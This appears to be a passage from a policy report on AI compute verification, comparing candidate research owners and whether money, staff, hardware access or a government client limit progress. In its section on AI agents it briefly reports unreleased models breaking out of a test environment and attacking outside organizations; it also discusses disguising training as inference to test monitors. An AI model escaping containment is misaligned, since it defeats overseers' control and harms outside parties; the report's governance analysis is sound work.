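Milton wants UK AISI to set up a verification team modeled on its existing teams for red-teaming and alignment research. The team would do its own research, fund outside groups and act as Britain's contact for international talks. The Institute for Progress thanks Milton for comments on its report, so his proposal and the institute's are not entirely independent.

Under the plan, AISI would first review existing projects, including Amodo's pilot, and might try to disguise training as inference to test whether the system detects it. AISI could do this without awarding any grants. It would also ask AI developers which tools they most want, then run an early round of grants, perhaps with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency or private donors. Joint experiments with companies and other governments would follow in 2027, the year Milton wants verification to be a main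 topic at the AI summit in Geneva.

AISI already tests frontier models, and it can call on the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of British intelligence that defends against hacking. Milton says AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Britain also has some standing with both rivals, the United States and China, since they signed the declaration at its 2023 AI summit.

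Money should not be a serious obstacle. The £10 million project Milton suggests is a sixth of the institute's planned annual budget, and a twelfth of the extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in October. It is not clear whether any of the new money will go to verification.

Hardware would be more of a problem. Milton acknowledges that Britain does not train frontier models, has struggled to build large data centers and has little influence over the AI supply chain. He suggests using Isambard, a national supercomputer, and the government's AI Growth Zones as testbeds. These would be enough for most experiments, but they would not give AISI power over an American chipmaker. AISI also depends on developers for access to frontier models, so it would have reason to hesitate before publishing something that embarrassed them. And because Britain is a close American ally, China might regard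 a British inspector as a second American one.

AISI would be reviewing the work of Milton's own company and might later fund it, so it should award any grants by open competition.

### A dedicated US project

The United States could also create a single verification project and give Nvidia a defense contract to work on it. The weakest point of the other proposals is that they rely on chipmakers' goodwill. A contract would instead let the government specify what Nvidia had to deliver and by when. The government could also pay for the inspectable firmware and shared keys that ordinary customers do not ask for.

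The Institute for Progress recommends a DARPA program that would be a smaller version of this and run alongside the consortium. The institute thinks DARPA has national security expertise that the consortium would lack, and that the work is urgent enough to justify pursuing several approaches at once.

The project's strength would be that staff with security clearances could learn how foreign agencies attack hardware and design against those attacks. Its main drawback would be that the Pentagon would probably classify at least some of the result, and a device with a secret design is of little use in an agreement with China. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about such functions, and a Pentagon contract to develop more of them would seem to confirm their suspicions, however good the engineering was. The project would also tie the work to one company's chips, while Google trains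 its models on its own chips and China increasingly makes its own.

The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories might house AI verification research because they have experience with tamper-resistant hardware. The Institute for Progress gives the department a supporting role alongside CAISI and does not propose moving verification there. That seems right for the research as a whole, since companies hold most of the relevant knowledge of chips and models, but the laboratories would be a good place to test enclosures and seals by attacking them.

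### Research with China

In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss what it would take for the two countries to do "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. They group the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They present none of these as ready and say workable arrangements will need more research and testing.

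Research with China could mean one shared program or two separate ones. In a shared program, engineers from both countries would design a device together, so each side would understand it from the start. That could prevent much of the later argument over whether someone had rigged it. But the engineers would need a place to work, chips that US export rules allowed both sides to use, and permission to discuss hardware security with a rival's engineers. The Senate bill on CAISI would prevent them from using CAISI's testbeds.

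Parallel programs would be easier to start. Each country would build its own tools in its own data centers, and the two would agree only on what the tools had to prove. They would then exchange copies for inspection. The Institute for Progress leans toward this approach. It suggests that American and Chinese officials discuss which technologies they would use and whether to rely on each other or a third party for audits, so that each side can plan its own research. However, the two programs would duplicate work, and China's would have to start almost from nothing because the country has hardly any researchers in this field.

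In either version, if an engineer finds a way to fool a network tap, both sides need to know about it to fix it. But the engineer's own government could also use it to cheat, so an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret. Joint tests would help only with the flaws that both sides were willing to reveal.

The US and Chinese governments have taken some preliminary steps. An AI risk dialogue was scheduled for September 2026, and Amodei credits the White House with steps that month to establish an incident hotline with China. A hotline lets each government tell the other about an accident and gives officials a reason to stay in touch, but it does not let either government check what it is told. Companies from both countries also signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

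### How the owners compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgments about each body as its supporters describe it, or as it would most likely look if someone set it up.

| Owner | Access to hardware | Ability to keep secrets | Independence from inspected firms | Credibility with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and industry | Good, if members contribute | Fair, since rival firms share it | Weak | Weak |
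| Philanthropy alone | Limited to what it can buy or borrow | Weak against state hackers | Fair, depending on donors | Fair |
| UK AISI team | Fair | Good | Fair to good | Weak to fair |
| US project with Nvidia | Very good for Nvidia's chips | Very good | Weak | Very weak |
| Joint US–China research | Difficult to arrange | Difficult | Good, if governments run it | Very good |
| Parallel US–China research | Each side uses its own | Good | Depends on each country | Good, if they exchange designs |

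The organizations closest to American chipmakers have the best access to hardware and can build the most, but China also has the most reason to distrust what they build. Secrecy creates a milder conflict, because methods of attacking the device may need to stay secret while the device itself has to be open to inspection. The organization responsible for the research could publish its designs and keep some of its test results confidential.

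Credibility may also depend less on who owns the research than the table suggests. The American weapons scientists in the Joint Verification Experiment were clearly not neutral, but the Soviet Union admitted them while its own scientists went to Nevada. For AI, an American body that let Chinese engineers take its devices apart, and accepted Chinese devices on similar terms, might be more credible than a neutral body that kept its designs secret.

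On that view, the consortium is the best candidate to build the tools, because it would bring together the hardware, the money and the companies. The one change its structure needs is that companies should supply machines and engineers but not vote on which claims to test or which failures to publish. UK AISI would be a good outside attacker, since that role fits Milton's modest first step and does not require Britain to control any chips. DARPA could pay for the riskier hardware.

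The objection to dividing the work among so many bodies is that it would recreate the problem the Institute for Progress started with, in which no contributor is required to deliver results. Several organizations can fund and carry out verification research, but one has to set deadlines and say publicly when the work is late. CAISI is the most plausible American choice, though Congress would have to add verification to its duties and give it more staff.

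None of these proposed owners appears to exist yet. Smaller steps so far include Anthropic's evaluators, a hotline, a paper with American and Chinese authors, and a contest under development. The most useful next step would probably be for the two governments to agree on two or three claims they might one day want to check. Agreeing on these would cost very little, and any of the proposed owners could then start work on the same problem.

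## Whether money, people or access to industry limits the speed

A shortage of money, skilled people, or access to hardware and firmware could be holding AI verification back, as could the lack of a client with a mandate to use the results. Each would produce different evidence. If money were the main problem, funders would be turning down good proposals. If it were people, employers would have funded posts they could not fill. If it were access, prototypes would be stalled because developers lacked chips or documentation. If it were the lack of a client, there would be finished tools that nobody had adopted.

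These traces are hard to find, partly because funders rarely publish the applications they reject. The four explanations also overlap, since money pays for both engineers and servers. A shortage may hardly matter while a team is sketching a design, then stop the project two years later.

### How long the tools should take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design each of the main tools and put it into use.

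| Tool | Years |
|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips in declared data centers | Under 1 |
| Network equipment that limits bandwidth between groups of chips | 1–2 |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | 1–3 |
| FlexHEG devices added to existing chips | 1–3 |
| FlexHEG features built into new chips | 2–5 |
| Chip location by timed signals | 2–4 |
| Re-running samples of declared work | 1–5 |
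| A data center that both sides trust | 1–6 |

They had low confidence in most of these figures and called their own assumptions very optimistic. Their main assumption was worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. Nothing like that has happened, so in a sense the timetable has not started. Two years later, the bandwidth limits should have been ready on this timetable, but the Institute for Progress found in August 2026 that most promising verification technologies did not yet have a working prototype.

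Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chip, which they think engineers might design, build and deploy in as little as several months of focused effort. That seems too fast for equipment that has to survive attack by a state. They expect new features inside chips to take several years, because the new chips would have to replace much of the existing stock. They think states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

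Aarne and colleagues, cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), give the longest estimate for on-chip tools. They estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the tools, and that the chips would then take another four years to spread widely enough. On that schedule, a project that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

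Scher and Thiergart also give a rough idea of the labor involved. They rate FlexHEGs, re-running and the trusted data center as "medium" in feasibility, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary advances in a year. A tool that needed the full 200 would take the roughly 50 people in the field four years of full-time work. At the $351,000 a person that the Institute for Progress allowed for CAISI staff, that work would cost about $70 million, or three and a half times Tom Milton's upper estimate of all spending so far. The estimate therefore supports two explanations, a shortage of people and a shortage of money.

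### Whether good proposals go unfunded

Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals gives the most detail on what a funder expected of applicants, and Longview does not seem to have expected many finished plans. Applicants could begin with 300 words, and Longview offered to help strong candidates develop a research plan and to pair them with collaborators. It was still looking for people to found its proposed FlexHEG organization, preferably with industry experience designing and manufacturing complex, security-critical systems.

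*AViD Workshop 2026* describes a similar offer from the Institute for Progress, which pays $10,000 for a winning proposal on AI verification or evaluation and then helps the winner find funding and a team. Presumably, some applicants have an idea but lack the money and people to carry it out.

This is weak evidence against the view that good projects are waiting for money. A short application form saves everyone time, and a funder may recruit applicants to have a better choice of projects. Neither Longview nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to have published how many good hardware proposals it rejected.

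Counting refused applications would also miss part of any funding shortage, because researchers write proposals to fit the money on offer. Nobody sends a $70 million plan to a funder with at most $10 million, so a field could be badly short of money even if no funder ever turned down a good application.

The initial budget for Longview's FlexHEG organization would be tight. Longview expected the design to take many person-years, but at the CAISI rate, its suggested initial grant of $2–10 million would pay for only about 6 to 28 person-years, before any spending on chips. Over three years, the longest Longview wanted to wait, the top of that range might just be enough for a team of ten, and the bottom would pay for two people.

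### Who is hiring

Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were all recruiting researchers and engineers to build verification prototypes in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Newcomers could also join a week-long hackathon in Cambridge, England, and pitch to funders and employers there. So at least three organizations had money for salaries, and others were paying to find them candidates.

That fits a shortage of people, but open posts alone do not show that nobody can fill them. Growing companies always have vacancies, and the employers do not appear to have said how long theirs stayed open or how many good candidates applied.

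The skills that verification research needs are in demand elsewhere. Baker and colleagues say experience in computer security research is especially useful, and work with large language models, distributed computing and AI chips often helps too. Longview notes that AI companies are also hiring for hardware security, and they can presumably pay more than a nonprofit.

The world has plenty of hardware security experts, but most have never worked on AI verification because it breaks their field's usual assumptions. Someone who designs a secure chip can normally trust at least one of the factory, the cloud company or the customer. In a treaty between rivals, a government could direct all of them to deceive the verifier together. Many of the security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed remarked on how different this was from the threats they usually consider. As of early 2025, most of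 the specific research problems that Baker and colleagues listed were getting little or no attention.

A good security engineer could probably learn the new assumptions in a few months, given a salary and someone to learn from. Money can therefore fix much of the shortage of people, with a delay. The exception is people who can lead a hardware project from design to manufacture. Hackathons will not train many of them, and they were scarce enough that Longview advertised for them.

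### What a team can buy and what it cannot

The Institute for Progress calls access to advanced AI hardware "a major bottleneck" for prototypes. It puts the price at hundreds of thousands of dollars for a server, over $3 million for a rack and perhaps tens of millions for a cluster. The server figure is consistent with the price of $30,000 that Baker and colleagues use for one Nvidia H100, since the eight chips in a server would alone cost $240,000.

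A team with enough money could buy all of this, so that part of the access problem is really a money problem.

A chipmaker's firmware code, its signing keys and the detailed design of the links between its chips are a different matter. They do not come with the rack. Several of the tools run into this:

- **Chip location.** To stop relying on the server's main processor, engineers could sign the replies inside the Nvidia chip itself, which outsiders may be unable to arrange without Nvidia's help.
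- **Offline licensing.** Longview listed as an open question whether current Nvidia chips could support it at all.
- **Network taps.** To see all the traffic between AI chips, engineers would have to modify proprietary hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. Taps placed further away see less.
- **Metering.** The H100 already counts its own operations, data transfers and power use. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because their designers meant them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them.

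Harack and colleagues think that new on-chip mechanisms might require the active participation of Nvidia and Huawei. Even if the companies took part, the verifier would have trouble confirming what they had built, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

Prototypes that visibly stalled for lack of chips are hard to find. Amodo has a rack of H200s and Lucid can use two servers, and neither appears to have reported stopping for that reason. But teams that could not get a server may never have started a prototype.

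The lack of access shows more clearly in what engineers choose to build. Naci Cankaya's system does not rely on the chips at all. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a way to infer what a data center is doing from tests of its memory. This was part of a discussion of designs that would not require operators to replace or modify their hardware. Without access, the engineers had little choice but to work this way, though these designs may be better, particularly for rivals who would never trust Nvidia's keys.

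### The missing client

The clearest sign that AI verification lacks buyers would be finished tools that nobody adopts, as happened with devices for inspecting nuclear warheads. The field has too few finished tools for this test, so comparing tools that have a buyer with tools that do not is more informative.

AI developers already want proof of which model produced an output, as protection against insiders who might tamper with a model, and Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. The subject got considerable attention at the May workshop, where Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles the small differences between repeated computations. Limits on training would depend on proof about the training itself, such as how much computing a run used, which the organizers listed as a direction for future research.

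Ansari finds the same pattern in a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms. Cloud companies' usage records and coarse power monitoring are ready to use, and both exist because companies need them to bill customers and run their buildings. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature.

Part of this gap is unrelated to demand. Repeating a chatbot's answer takes seconds, while a training run can take months and thousands of chips, so researchers would probably have started with the easier problem anyway. But the lack of a commercial market also matters, and leaves governments as the obvious customer.

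A client would also decide how good a tool has to be. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Even without disguise, 95% accuracy means about 500 mistakes in every 10,000 jobs. A government that planned to treat each alarm as a violation could not use such a tool, but one that only needed to decide where to send inspectors might find it good enough. Engineers can't tell whether to keep improving the accuracy until they know how the client would use the tool.

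For now, researchers have to look for their own client. Longview required applicants to give a concrete plan for how their work would influence industry, because it thought major chipmakers might design and manufacture the final versions.

### The steps that money can shorten

Money is most useful where several people can work at once. A funder can pay three teams to try three tamper-resistant enclosures in parallel, buy a second rack so the attackers don't have to wait for the designers, or hire a contractor to make circuit boards. The funder could also offer larger rewards for finding flaws. According to Baker and colleagues, even companies that pay outsiders to report hardware flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, and Nvidia had no such program when they wrote.

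**Replacing chips** is much harder to speed up. Scher and Thiergart expect new chips to take more than a year to become a large share of the world's computing power, on top of design time. In principle, a government could pay owners to scrap their chips early. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips now in the world would cost around $600 billion, and factories would still have to make the replacements.

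Red-teaming takes time because much of the work has to happen in order. Attackers find a flaw, designers fix it, and the attackers start again on the new version. Adding attackers will uncover the first flaws sooner, but they can't test a repair until the designers finish it. If the flaw is in the hardware, the repair may have to wait for the next generation of chips. A certificate is a poor substitute for red-teaming, as Intel learned in 2020 when a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module that had a high rating.

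The best security testers also need hardware makers to cooperate. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of the hardware flaws it discovered in 2024. One laboratory did about 90% of its red-teaming on open-source hardware, which is easier to study and whose makers are more willing to change it. Publishing a design may therefore speed up its testing more than a larger budget would.

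Manufacturing falls in between. Precise monitoring might need one sensor for every AI chip, or millions in total, and Scher and Thiergart expect mass production to take many months or a couple of years. Production would be faster with a second production line, or if the verifier accepted one sensor per server rack and a larger margin of error.

Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots first, then expert red-teaming, then manufacturing, because the organizations that can do the later steps have limited time. This order avoids wasting a top security team's time on a design that would have failed anyway, but it takes longer than overlapping the steps. A government in a great hurry might start manufacturing before the red team had finished, and risk having to throw away a million flawed sensors.

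### An illustrative schedule

This example uses invented numbers to show how these limits interact. Suppose a team starts work in January 2027 on a system of network taps and servers for re-running computations. Each stage begins when the one before it ends. The table breaks down the time by what the team is short of, and the "fixed" column covers waiting that extra resources would not shorten.

| Stage (months) | Money | Staff | Access | Fixed | Total |
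|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and first prototype | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Getting hardware and documentation | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Red-teaming and repairs | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Manufacture and installation | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| **Whole project** | **8** | **16** | **12** | **12** | **48** |

If doubling a resource halves the time it accounts for, the length of the project in months is

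T = 12 + 8/m + 16/s + 12/a

where m, s and a are the amounts of money, staff and access compared with the starting level.

| Change | Months | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | December 2030 |
| Budget doubled | 44 | August 2030 |
| Access doubled | 42 | June 2030 |
| Staff doubled | 40 | April 2030 |
| All three doubled | 30 | June 2029 |

Doubling staff saves the most time only because staffing accounts for the most months in the example. Doubling any one resource saves eight months at most, because the team soon runs into the other limits.

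The example also understates what money can do, since it assumes that a bigger budget buys only equipment and production. Suppose the funder could also pay for twice the staff, and that half of the 12 access months were spent waiting for chips it could buy. The project would then take 33 months and finish in September 2029, only three months later than if everything were doubled. The difference remains because the chipmaker would not sell the documentation. This estimate ignores the time it takes to hire people.

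The lack of a client has a much larger effect. In the original schedule, the tested design is ready at the end of August 2029. If governments don't agree to install it until January 2032, the project finishes in April 2033. Doubling all three resources would then finish the project only five months earlier, in November 2032, because a design completed sooner would wait longer for governments to agree.

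### What AI agents change

AI agents now do a good deal of software engineering, so they might ease the shortage of people without new hiring. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

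AI agents can do much of the work in verification research, such as writing the code that fingerprints network traffic, simulating a training run disguised as inference, or looking for flaws in the software on a monitoring device. Anthropic said in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

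Formal verification could benefit even more. Proving that code or a circuit behaves as intended takes so much skilled labor that it has mostly been limited to small systems. Baker and colleagues think AI could reduce the cost, and Adam Chlipala of MIT told the May workshop that cheaper proofs could play a major part in eliminating software and hardware flaws. A computer can check such a proof, so it matters little whether a person or a model wrote it.

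Zero-knowledge proofs are another good candidate because anyone can measure whether a new method is faster. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a language model's output took about 500,000 times as much computing as producing it. Researchers have been narrowing the gap since, and the workshop's organizers thought real-time proofs for frontier models were increasingly plausible in the coming years.

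Agents are less help with laboratory work because they cannot yet open a server, fit a tap to a cable and check whether the cooling still works. They may get better at working out what undocumented firmware does, which would ease the access problem a little. But studying code will not reveal a signing key that the maker has kept out of it. In the illustrative schedule, agents that did the work of ten times the staff would cut the project from 48 months to about 34, and even unlimited staff would cut it only to 32.

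Agents could also create new work. A hostile state would have them too, so a device that withstood human attackers in 2027 might need retesting a year later. Scher and Thiergart warn that building tools to withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult. Each side would also want to know what the other's agents had put into the code. Chinese officials could reasonably worry about hidden weaknesses in a monitoring device designed by an American model. American officials also have reason for caution, because unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside organizations. Formal proofs would ease some of these worries if both sides agreed on what to prove.

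The same agents also speed up the development that a verifier would check. OpenAI and Anthropic leaders have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. If the company leaders are right, a four-year project that began in January 2027 would finish too late to help with the first agreements, even if agents shortened it by a year. The institute expects that governments would then have to rely heavily on their intelligence agencies.

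Automation could also weaken whistleblower programs, one of the few methods ready now. Baker and colleagues point out that a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people who might report violations. They suggest that developers could train AI systems that work as engineers to report violations too, though a determined government could leave that training out.

### Which shortage matters at each stage

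A shortage of people seems to limit early design the most. Longview was looking for founders and helping applicants write plans, while three of the main employers were hiring. More money would help, mainly by paying security researchers to switch fields, and AI agents may soon do much of the routine engineering. But neither will quickly supply people who have already taken a secure device from design to production.

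For **prototypes**, the evidence suggests that hardware limits the speed, and the case for more money is strongest here. The costs are known and large compared with existing grants, and teams can buy most of what they need for network taps, power sensors and re-running. A few tens of millions of dollars would probably speed up this stage more than any other. On-chip tools are the exception, because researchers need the chipmaker's help however many chips they buy.

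Red-teaming is probably limited most by a shortage of skilled attackers with the access they need. Amodo found that nobody had begun attacking a system for re-running computations, and Lucid's red team was just starting. More money would pay for attackers and a testbed, but it can't make a chipmaker explain its firmware. A large customer or a government might be able to.

Manufacturing and installing verification devices depends on having a client. No charity will put sensors in hundreds of data centers without their owners' consent, and no company has a reason to make a million devices without an order. The nuclear record is stronger evidence for this than anything in AI, where hardly any tool has been developed far enough for a government to refuse it.

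The client also matters at earlier stages, though less. Engineers can build a network tap without knowing who will use it, and most of what they learn will carry over to the next version. But when they choose between one sensor per chip and one per rack, or decide whose factory should make the secure processor, they need an answer from someone who will have to negotiate the agreement.
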